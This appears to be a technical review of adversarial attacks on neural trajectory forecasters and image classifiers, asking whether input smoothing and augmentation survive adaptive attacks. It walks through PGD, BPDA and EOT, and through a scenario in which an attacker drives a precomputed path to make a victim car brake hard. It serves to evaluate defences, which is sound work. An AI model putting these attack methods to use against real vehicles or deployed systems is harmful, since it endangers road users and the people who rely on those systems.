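# Input smoothing and data augmentation as defences for neural predictors under adaptive attack

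## Neural predictors, adversarial inputs and the two defences

An adversarial input is one that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err. Such inputs have been studied longest in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a right label into a wrong one. Networks that output quantities instead of labels have the same weakness, including those that automated cars use to forecast the movements of other traffic. Two of the defences that are easiest to apply are smoothing the input before it reaches the network and training the network on randomly altered data. Neither needs a new architecture, and an engineer can add smoothing to a finished model without retraining it. It is harder to measure whether these defences still help against an attacker who knows about them.

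### The forecasting task

A trajectory forecaster predicts the likely positions of the road users around a vehicle over the next few seconds from their recent positions. In an automated car, it receives those recent positions from the software that detects and tracks objects, and passes its forecast to the planner, which chooses the car's own path and speed. For example, the planner brakes if a neighbouring car is forecast to cut in, but not if that car is forecast to stay in its lane. Because the planner acts on the forecast, the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) treats attacks on forecasters as one of the risks to trajectory planning.

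Apolloscape, a public dataset from Baidu's self-driving project, illustrates the prediction task. *TrafficPredict* (2018) introduced its trajectory data, which the researchers produced by tracking the surrounding traffic in recordings from a car's cameras and laser scanner. According to *GRIP++* (2019), which presents a forecasting network of the same name, the car drove through urban rush hours and the data have two frames per second, with 53 minutes for training and 50 for testing. They include cars, buses, pedestrians and bicycles. In the usual task, as *Robust Trajectory Forecasting for Multiple Intelligent Agents in Dynamic Scene* (2020) describes it, the forecaster receives three seconds of movement and predicts the next three. For each road user, that means six past positions and six future ones, or twelve numbers in and twelve out. This window is a convention, and *TrafficPredict*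 reported results for two seconds observed and three predicted. Most networks also process the neighbours' tracks, and some add headings or a map.

Write $X$ for the observed history of one road user, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for its recorded future positions and $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ for the forecast $f(X)$. Two error measures dominate the field, the average and the final displacement error:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert_2,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert_2 .$$

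Take a car driving straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and a forecast of three positions that slows a little and drifts to the left:

| Step | True position (m) | Forecast (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (9.4, 0.8) | 1 |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (13.8, 1.6) | 2 |

The ADE is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 metre and the FDE is 2 metres. Neither number gives the direction of the error, which matters for planning. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) therefore also measure the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. In the example, the forecast deviates by an average of 0.8 metres to the left and 0.6 metres to the rear. They consider an average deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half a lane, likely to change what the car does.

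Comparing published figures is complicated because some forecasters output several candidate paths, and papers score them differently. Zhang and colleagues use the most probable path. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, use the best of five. The attack objective in Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, averages over all candidates. The best of five can never be worse than the average of the five, so neither ADE nor Robust ADE (the ADE on attacked inputs) can be compared directly between papers.

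### Attacks as constrained maximisation

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the history and looks for the one that does most harm:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \text{ADE}\big(f(X+\delta),\,Y\big),\qquad S=\{\delta:\ |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every coordinate } j\}.$$

Here $Y$ is the recorded future and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation bound. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the general form for image models as a search within a small region around the original input for the point that most deceives the model. Without the bound, the attacker could move the history anywhere, and a changed forecast would then be the correct response to a different history.

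The bound on changes to an image approximates what a person would overlook, whereas researchers base the bound for traffic on the room a car has in its lane. Zhang and colleagues allow each observed position to move by up to 1 metre, because a car about 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre free on either side. Cao and colleagues use limits of 0.5 and 1 metre per coordinate, which is a slightly looser rule because a point that moves 1 metre along both axes ends up 1.41 metres away.

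A path can respect such a bound and still be undrivable. Zhang and colleagues therefore require speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue in *AdvDO* that dataset statistics are too coarse, citing accelerations above 20 m/s² in nuScenes, another urban dataset, when a top sports car manages about 10. The example is not quite fair, because the three-deviation rule permits only about 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes. On Apolloscape, though, the objection seems right, because the rule permits 9.9 m/s², which lets any vehicle accelerate nearly like a sports car. *AdvDO* instead perturbs acceleration and curvature and computes the path from them with a simple model of vehicle motion.

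$Y$ is also a problem, because the formula compares the forecast with the vehicle's future in the original recording, which the vehicle may no longer be able to reach after the perturbation. Schumann and colleagues give the example of a driver who means to turn left. If the perturbed approach makes the turn physically impossible, a forecast of "no left turn" is correct but has a large ADE. They therefore perturb the future path as well, within limits, so that the whole movement stays drivable and keeps its original manoeuvre. Attacks that don't do this may overstate the harm.

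### What the attacker does, and what the attacker knows

The attacks in this literature work without breaking into the car's computer. In the scenario of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker drives near the victim along a path computed beforehand. The victim's sensors record that path correctly, but the forecaster wrongly predicts that the attacker's vehicle will be in the victim's lane a few seconds later. The planner then brakes for a lane change that does not happen, which risks a rear-end collision on a motorway. In one simulated case, the planning rule called for a deceleration of 12 m/s², beyond the software's limit for normal driving. *AdvDO* reports collisions and off-road driving, also in simulation, and its attack can shift the forecast for a third vehicle that the attacker does not control.

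To carry this out, the attacker has to guess where the surrounding traffic will be during the attack, compute the path and then follow it exactly, presumably under software control. The predictor also makes a new forecast about every half second, and consecutive forecasts use overlapping stretches of the same driven path. A perturbation that ruins one forecast may not ruin the next, so it is harder to keep the forecasts wrong over time than to cause a single wrong one.

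Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the error changes with each input number. *AdvDO* justifies granting the attacker this much knowledge by Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Zhang and colleagues implement such an attack with particle swarm optimisation, which keeps ten candidate perturbations and adjusts them according to the errors they produce.

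*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only yes-or-no feedback on whether the forecast was wrong by more than a set threshold. The method starts from a perturbed path that already succeeds and moves it towards the original, alternating sideways and inward steps and discarding any that make the attack fail. With perturbations below 0.45 metres, it made forecasters misjudge the intended manoeuvre in 41 to 81 per cent of cases. However, the feedback comes from comparing the forecast with the recorded future, and an attacker in traffic sees neither. They would have to infer it from something visible, perhaps whether the car brakes.

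### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference attack for image classifiers. For a forecaster with six observed positions, PGD works as follows.

1. Choose a starting perturbation inside $S$, either zero or a random point.
2. Add it to the history, run the forecaster and compute the ADE.
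3. Compute the gradient of the ADE with respect to the twelve input coordinates. This is the calculation that training uses to adjust a network's weights, carried through to the input.
4. Move every coordinate by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error.
5. Project the result back into $S$, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted point. For a bound on each coordinate this is clipping: with a bound of 1 metre, a coordinate that goes from 0.97 to 1.02 returns to 1.
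6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the most harmful perturbation found.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\delta^{m+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta^{m}+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\text{ADE})\big),$$

where $\Pi_S$ is the projection. (The name says "descent" because many papers minimise the negative of the error.)

Zhang and colleagues change two of the steps. They replace the fixed step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to earlier gradients, and run it for up to 100 rounds. Instead of projecting, they shrink the entire perturbation by one factor until it satisfies every constraint. If one position is displaced by 1.25 metres and the other five are within bounds, projection would trim only that position, whereas their rule multiplies all six displacements by 0.8. This makes it convenient to enforce limits on speed and acceleration together with the 1-metre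 bound, but it can make the attack less harmful than the constraints allow.

Every variant of PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, since the error it finds is attainable but a larger one may exist elsewhere in $S$. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated, worse points could exist. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so applying it to forecasters is an assumption. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative, but a defence can make them misleading or useless.

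### The defences

Filter smoothing replaces each observed position by a fixed average of its neighbours in time. Zhang and colleagues use the plainest version,

$$s'_i=\tfrac13\,(s_{i-1}+s_i+s_{i+1}),$$

with a special rule needed at the two ends, where one neighbour is missing. Their reason was an observation about the attacks: adversarial paths change acceleration often, and normal driving seldom does. A designer can smooth the data in both training and use, or leave the trained model alone and smooth only those paths that a separate detector flags as suspicious.

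Random augmentation changes only the training data, so it adds no computation when the predictor is used. Zhang and colleagues pick half of the training trajectories at random and add random perturbations within the same physical limits as the attack. They leave the recorded futures unchanged, so the network learns to give roughly the same forecast for a slightly perturbed history.

Adversarial training also alters the training data, but it searches for the alterations. At each step it attacks the current model, then updates the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$ on what the attack found:

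$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,X+\delta,\,Y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from above, and in practice a few rounds of PGD approximate it (Cao and colleagues use two rounds to train their robust forecaster). Each update then takes several passes through the network instead of one. Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training because of this extra computation and because they expected a model trained against one attack goal to generalise poorly to others. Adversarial training is the alternative against which to judge the two defences, which need less computation.

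A further method shares a name with the first and little else. Randomized smoothing, which Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, brought to forecasters, makes $N$ copies of the history, adds independent random noise $\eta_i$ to each, runs the forecaster on all of them and averages the forecasts:

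$$g_N(X)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X+\eta_i).$$

The filter averages positions in the input, and the network then runs once. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, 20 in this case, and averages the outputs. The two methods have different effects on a forecaster that extends the last observed velocity in a straight line. Its output is a linear function of the input, so zero-mean noise cancels in the average and randomized smoothing leaves the forecast unchanged, apart from sampling error. The filter changes the last two positions, and therefore the forecast, whenever the path bends or the speed varies. "Smoothing" without a qualifier could mean either method, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

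### The quantity to measure

Suppose the undefended forecaster has a Robust ADE of $R_0$. An attack computed without regard to the defence gives the defended forecaster a Robust ADE of $R_s$, and an adaptive attack, one optimised against the forecaster and its defence together, gives $R_a$. The share of the apparent protection that survives is

$$\frac{R_0-R_a}{R_0-R_s}.$$

In an invented example, the error is 6 metres without the defence, 3 metres with it under the first attack and 5 metres with it under the second. The defence seems to halve the error, but only a third of that gain remains under the second attack. A defence can also raise ADE when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report 11 per cent more error on normal trajectories when they combine augmentation with smoothing in training. A car forecasts ordinary traffic all day and may never meet an attacker, so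 this added error can easily outweigh a modest benefit under attack.

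## What makes an attack adaptive

An attack can measure $R_a$ only if it targets the whole defended system, $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the preprocessing, such as a smoothing filter, and $f$ is the predictor that receives its output. Augmentation has no $g$ and changes $f$ itself, so an adaptive attack on that defence targets the augmented model.

Attackers can approach $f(g(x))$ in four ways. A static attacker computes a perturbation on $f$ alone and submits the result to the full system. A transfer attacker computes it on some other model and hopes it also works on the target. A query attacker treats $f(g(x))$ as a black box and need not know that $g$ exists. An adaptive attacker knows $g$ and optimises through it, so every step accounts for $g$'s effect on the perturbation. These categories can overlap. For example, a transfer attack becomes adaptive if the attacker's substitute model includes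 a copy of $g$.

### A worked example

A forecaster simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the four can differ. A car drives along the middle of its lane, and $s_1,\dots,s_6$ are its observed sideways offsets from the middle in metres, all zero. The forecaster repeats the last observed step, so its forecast of the next offset is

$$f(s)=s_6+(s_6-s_5)=2s_6-s_5 .$$

The attacker may shift each offset by up to 1 metre, and for simplicity there is no limit on speed or acceleration. The true next offset is zero, so any nonzero forecast is an error. Against $f$ alone, the best attack shifts $s_5$ by −1 metre and $s_6$ by +1 metre, which produces an error of 3 metres.

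Now put the three-point moving average in front. At the end of the track, let it average only $s_5$ and $s_6$. The defended forecast becomes

$$f(g(s))=2\cdot\frac{s_5+s_6}{2}-\frac{s_4+s_5+s_6}{3}=-\tfrac13 s_4+\tfrac23 s_5+\tfrac23 s_6 .$$

| Attacker | Shift of $s_4$, $s_5$, $s_6$ (m) | Error of $f(g(s))$ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0, −1, +1 | 0 |
| Transfer | −1, 0, +1 | 1 |
| Query | −1, +1, +1 | 1.67 |
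| Adaptive | −1, +1, +1 | 1.67 |

The static attack fails completely because its two shifts cancel in the filter. It does not change $s_4$, which $f$ does not use, and it moves $s_5$ in the wrong direction for the defended system. The transfer attacker in the table designs its attack against a forecaster that repeats the average of the last two steps, and it does some damage by luck. The query attacker submits the original track and then six versions, each with one offset slightly changed, to find out how every offset affects the forecast. Seven queries are enough because the system is linear, but a neural network would take many more.

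In the notation of the previous section, $R_0$ is 3, $R_s$ is 0 and $R_a$ is 1.67, so 44 per cent of the apparent protection remains. Another forecaster or another rule for the end of the track would give a different percentage.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found the same thing with a real filter, which replaces each pixel of an image with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This is the two-dimensional version of the moving average for tracks. When they computed perturbations on the classifier without the filter, blurring undid 80 per cent of those that had only just fooled it. But a fixed average is mathematically the same as an extra layer at the front of the network, and when they ran the same attack through that layer, they needed no larger perturbations than against the unprotected classifier. According to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner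 (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gradients through the combined system are often enough to defeat any smooth, differentiable $g$.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The adaptive attacker has to know $g$, but under Kerckhoffs's principle, which *AdvDO* invoked for trajectory forecasters, a defence's security should not depend on keeping $g$ secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated the principle in 1883 for military ciphers, arguing that only the key should need to be secret. The enemy would sooner or later get hold of a design that a whole army used, and replacing the design would be slow, whereas the users could change a key whenever they liked.

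A car maker is in much the same position as the army. It installs the same preprocessing in every car of a model, and anyone who buys one can try to examine it. Filter smoothing is also easy to guess, because an attacker who considers moving averages over three, five and seven positions has probably covered most of the plausible designs. The closest thing to a key is the random numbers that a randomised defence draws afresh for each input. Athalye and colleagues assume an attacker who has the network, its parameters and the defence, but knows only the distribution of the random draws, not their values. A maker could arguably treat the parameters as secret too, but they would make a poor key because they are identical in every car and replacing them means retraining the network.

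One objection to adaptive tests is that real attackers know less than these tests assume. Someone who wants to make a car brake on a motorway probably has no copy of its forecaster, and the attack is hard to carry out even when there is no filter to account for. On this view, a static or transfer test better reflects the danger to a car, and an adaptive test exaggerates it.

That seems reasonable as an estimate of today's risk, but it is a weak argument for a defence, because ignorance hampers the attacker with or without one. Carlini and Wagner measured the effects of limited access and of a defence on images of handwritten digits. They split the training data in half, trained a network on each half, gave the attacker access to only one of the networks and tried the resulting perturbations on the other. Against undefended networks the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time, with an average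 distortion of 5.1 (the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image). An attacker with full access needed only 2.05. When they retrained the networks to put adversarial images into a class of their own, the attack again succeeded 98 per cent of the time, with a distortion of 5.3. Lack of access had increased the distortion needed to about two and a half times its original level, and the defence increased it by a further 4 per cent.

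The attacker in this test still knew what kind of defence was in use. An attacker without that knowledge might do worse, but the defender would lose this advantage once attackers learned what kind of defence it was.

Weak tests also tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defender who runs only such attacks can therefore expect to report more than 50 per cent accuracy, however good or bad the defence is. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed static attack is very little evidence of that.

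### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated ten methods from seven papers, including the blurring filter. All ten were meant to detect adversarial images so that the system could reject them. They tested each method against an attacker who did not know about the detector and, if that attack failed, against one who knew everything about it. They tried an attacker with partial knowledge only where the first attack had failed and the second had succeeded. They used the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, so a useful defence should force it to use larger ones. For the attacker with full knowledge, they wrote objectives that reward fooling the classifier and the detector together.

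Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know of them. The designers had mostly tested them against weak attacks. One detector caught 99 per cent of the images that simple attacks produced, but only 81 per cent of those from a stronger attack, and it raised false alarms on 28 per cent of ordinary images. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors, five added no robustness, three added slightly, and two helped only on the simpler data.

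One of the failures bears directly on filter smoothing. A detector for handwritten digits relied on a real statistical difference between natural and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the image borders, which are almost always blank in this dataset and which the usual attacks slightly discolour. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, so the detector had learned a feature of existing attacks that other adversarial images need not share. The frequent changes of acceleration that led Zhang and colleagues to their filter may also be specific to the attacks they studied, which were not designed to avoid such changes.

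The most resistant of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected an image if the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the adversarial images. They found that the attack's objective was badly scaled, which made the gradient search perform poorly. They replaced it with an objective that rewards fooling many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and the new attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The defence still made the attack harder. The distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits and about fivefold on photographs, though the changes to the photographs remained invisible. They consider this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break. If they had stopped at their first attack, they could have accurately reported that the detector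 caught 60 per cent of adversarial images under an adaptive attack.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of proposed defences whose designers tested them against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this better practice had produced better defences, they selected thirteen that the main machine-learning conferences had accepted. They chose these to illustrate different ideas, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the field. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the original attacks had failed, built the simplest attack that might succeed, and revised it as they learned more. Their attacks weakened all thirteen, leaving most no more robust than an undefended model.

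Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all thirteen papers had included adaptive attacks. This slightly overstates the case, since in their own case studies they found no explicit adaptive analysis in three of the papers. One of these three defences compresses each image before classifying it and is meant to stop attacks that change only a few pixels. Its designers had computed perturbations on the classifier without compression and then checked whether compression removed them, which is the static attack from the worked example. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the compression step and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended model.

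The other cases are more instructive because their designers had tried to attack their defences adaptively. Mixup inference blends each input with several other images and averages the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 42.5 per cent without the defence. With it, accuracy was 63.4 per cent under a static attack and about 57 per cent under the designers' adaptive attack, so about 69 per cent of the apparent gain seemed to remain. But their adaptive attack averaged several finished perturbations, each from a search that had worked poorly. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the gradient calculation at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9 per cent and left only 7 per cent of the gain.

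The faults in the original tests had little in common, as these five cases on CIFAR-10 show:

| Defence | Weakness of the original attack | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup inference | Averaged finished perturbations | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image) | Ignored the randomness when computing gradients | 35% | 15% |
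| *k*-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest activations in each layer) | Followed gradients that hold only over tiny distances | 13.1% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity (several deliberately dissimilar networks) | Stopped after too few steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (a separate detector for each class) | Spent effort on detectors that did not matter | 30% | 11% |

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on what the attacker knows and aims at. Its strength also depends on whether its objective matches the attacker's goal, whether the gradients are informative and whether the search runs long enough. Standard attacks were enough to break the ensemble. Larger steps, more steps and repeated runs cut its accuracy from 48 to 7 per cent, and a second standard attack cut it to zero. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without checking whether it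 suited their own. For example, the ME-Net evaluation used BPDA, which substitutes a gradient for steps that have none, but not EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. An effective attack on ME-Net needed both.

Training on a weak attack can also do harm, by making a combined defence less robust than adversarial training alone. When the ME-Net team combined their method with adversarial training, the network's accuracy under the new attack was 32 per cent, whereas adversarial training alone gives the same network more than 40 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst inputs.

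Changes that make an attack succeed against one defence do not carry over to the next. More steps defeated the ensemble, but against *k*-winners-take-all, increasing the steps from 40 to 400 made the objective fluctuate without reliable progress. That attack succeeded only after Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image. Such averaging would not have helped against the per-class detectors, which involve no randomness and needed a different objective. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

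That conclusion now looks too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for a combination of components from earlier attacks that suits a given defence. On 24 defences, it did about as well as the leading standard suite of attacks or better, and for ten of the models it found between 3 and 51 per cent more adversarial examples. Its developers claim only that it automates part of the work. The search is limited to components that somebody has already thought of, so if the tool fails to break a new kind of defence, that does not establish that the defence is sound.

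### The same mistake in privacy research

Defences for large language models, like those against adversarial images, have often looked much stronger against fixed attacks than against attacks adapted to them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports the same pattern for defences against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct a recognisable picture of someone in its training data. The attacker adjusts the input to a face-generating program until the classifier firmly identifies the generated face as the chosen person. Researchers usually test defences with one such attack at its published settings, even when a defence alters the gradients that the attack follows.

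Smith and colleagues left the classifiers and the face generator as they were and changed two things about the search. They replaced its objective with one of two versions of cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training classifiers, and they made the initial step size ten times larger. One of the two versions borrows an idea from a defence called NegLS, and keeps a usable gradient even when the classifier is already almost certain. They then counted how many reconstructions an independent classifier attributed to the right person. These are some of the results on FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity faces:

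| Classifier | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

Across the practical defences on this dataset, leakage rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59, with the largest increase for NegLS. Leakage from the undefended classifier also rose, so part of the increase comes from a better attack in general and not from weaknesses in the defences. A fairer measure is each defence's advantage over the undefended classifier when both face the strongest attack. That advantage shrinks from 72 percentage points to 28 for NegLS and from 42 to 10 for Trap-MID. For TL-DMI it falls from 67 to 51, which is still substantial.

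The original tests of NegLS included both a larger step size and cross-entropy, but never the two together. Combining them raises leakage to 46.7 per cent, even with the plain version of cross-entropy. The effect depends on the setting, though. On CelebA, a second dataset of faces, leakage from the NegLS classifier rose only from 34.0 to 35.9 per cent. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to another inversion attack, it reached 53.2 per cent against NegLS, up from 8.7, but against most of the other classifiers the attack did better with its original settings.

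## Gradient obfuscation: its three forms and the attacks that undo them

A defence obfuscates gradients when harmful inputs remain within the perturbation bound but the gradients are useless for finding them. Even an attacker who knows everything about the defence can then fail. PGD stalls, and the model looks robust. PGD also stalls on a model that really is robust, because the loss is nearly flat across the whole permitted region and no harmful input exists. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that it is hard to tell whether a defence has removed the harmful inputs or only made them harder to find. A stalled attack does not settle the question, because a gradient describes the loss at a single point and robustness depends on every point within the bound.

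### A rounding step

The earlier forecaster, which repeats the last observed step, predicts a next sideways offset of $2s_6-s_5$. With $s_5$ fixed at zero, the forecast is $2s_6$, which has a slope of 2 everywhere. If the attacker can shift only $s_6$, by up to 1 metre, and wants to push the forecast as far as possible to one side, PGD moves steadily to $s_6=1$, where the error is 2 metres. Suppose a preprocessor now rounds the input offset to the nearest multiple of either half a metre or 3 metres.

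| $s_6$ (m) | Forecast, no rounding (m) | Forecast, 0.5 m grid (m) | Forecast, 3 m grid (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With either grid, the slope at $s_6=0$ is zero. PGD steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and finds no error. For the 3-metre grid that is the right answer. For the half-metre grid the right answer is 2 metres, exactly as without the defence. (The 3-metre grid makes a poor forecaster, of course, because it also puts a car that really has moved 1.4 metres towards the next lane back in the middle of its own.)

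A random starting point would reach the full 2 metres one time in eight, but only because there is a single number to guess. A track has twelve numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of obfuscation by their causes. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, either because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for example, shatters gradients by replacing each colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, which has a one for each full tenth. A slight change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

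BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, runs the true defence $g$ forwards and uses a differentiable stand-in $\tilde g$ only to compute the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\;\approx\; J_{\tilde g}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)} ,$$

where $J_{\tilde g}$ is the matrix of the stand-in's derivatives. One round of the attack goes as follows.

1. Compute $u=g(x)$ with the true defence and run the network $f$ on $u$.
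2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$ in the ordinary way.
3. Multiply it by the derivative of $\tilde g$ where the derivative of $g$ would normally go.
4. Take a PGD step and project the result back inside the bound.

Many preprocessors change ordinary inputs very little, and for those the simplest stand-in is the identity function, $\tilde g(x)=x$. Its derivative is 1, so step 3 is unnecessary. In the rounding example, the attacker then computes a slope of 2 at every point and reaches $s_6=1$ after ten rounds with steps of 0.1 metre.

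For thermometer encoding with $l$ levels, Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for the $k$-th entry of the row,

$$\tilde\tau_k(x)=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

Rounding the ramp up gives the true code. The printed formula rounds down, which must be a mistake, because that would turn almost every colour into a row of zeros. On CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and each allowed to change by at most 0.031, the designers' own attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50 per cent. BPDA reduced it to 0 per cent at the same bound, and to 1 per cent at about half that bound.

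The true defence has to stay in the forward pass, because otherwise the attack targets a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images with a generative model.

The attack can work with an inaccurate stand-in. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out as long as the approximate gradient points roughly in a direction that increases the attack's objective. Having $g(x)$ close to $x$ does not quite guarantee this, because the attack uses derivatives rather than values.

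The three-point moving average is a counterexample. Approximating it with the identity makes the attack fail, even though the filter leaves the sideways offsets of a car in the middle of its lane unchanged. The attacker follows the gradient of the unfiltered forecaster and ends up with the static attack, which the filter cancels completely. An attack through the filter's real derivative succeeds. A moving average has an exact derivative, so there is no reason to approximate it, and anyone who applied BPDA to filter smoothing out of habit could wrongly conclude that the defence works.

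Mistakes of this kind are apparently common. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, warn that BPDA often weakens attacks unless the attacker applies it very carefully. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original test of ME-Net had used too coarse an approximation. The random deletion of pixels is differentiable, so only the reconstruction of the image needs a stand-in. They also suggested estimating the gradient from the system's outputs, which needs no stand-in.

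*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) describes a defence that relies on an image generator. Replacing the generator's derivative with the identity fails because it gives a gradient of zero. That failure rules out only one stand-in and is not evidence of robustness. PGD with ordinary gradients did work, reducing accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, from 84 to 37 per cent.

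### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at prediction time. If the defence draws new random numbers for every input, a perturbation that works against one draw may fail against the next. A forecaster that samples random latent variables to generate its candidate paths has stochastic gradients even without a defence.

The attacker cannot know the next draw but can aim at the average over all of them. This is EOT, or expectation over transformation. For a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$,

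$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,L\big(f(t(x))\big)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x))\big)\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x))\big).$$

At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defended model $k$ times with fresh random draws and moves along the average of the $k$ gradients. If the random transformation also has no useful derivative, the attacker can compute each gradient with BPDA. The draws need to be fresh because perturbations can overfit to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues found that this had happened when the designers of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images attacked it with a small fixed set of patterns.

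Sampling noise falls only with the square root of $k$, so halving it takes four times the computation. Suppose the noise in one coordinate of the gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation five times the true value. A single draw then gives the right sign 58 per cent of the time, ten draws 74 per cent and a hundred draws 98 per cent. Some of the errors also cancel over the many steps of PGD, so no fixed number of draws makes a test adequate. Athalye and colleagues used ten per step against one defence. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), which proposes altering each image by running an attack on it before classification, reports a test with 500. Athalye and colleagues don't count the extra computation as protection, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but succeeds just as often.

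More draws can't help where the averaged gradient is misleading. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that EOT improves the estimate of the gradient at the current input but gives no information about the gradient a short distance away. The rounding example has no randomness, so every draw gives a zero gradient and the average is zero too. Averaging the forecasts over nearby inputs does work there. If the attacker spreads the trial offsets evenly over a quarter of a metre on either side of $s_6$, the steps disappear and the averages lie exactly on the line $2s_6$. Comparing two such averages gives the slope.

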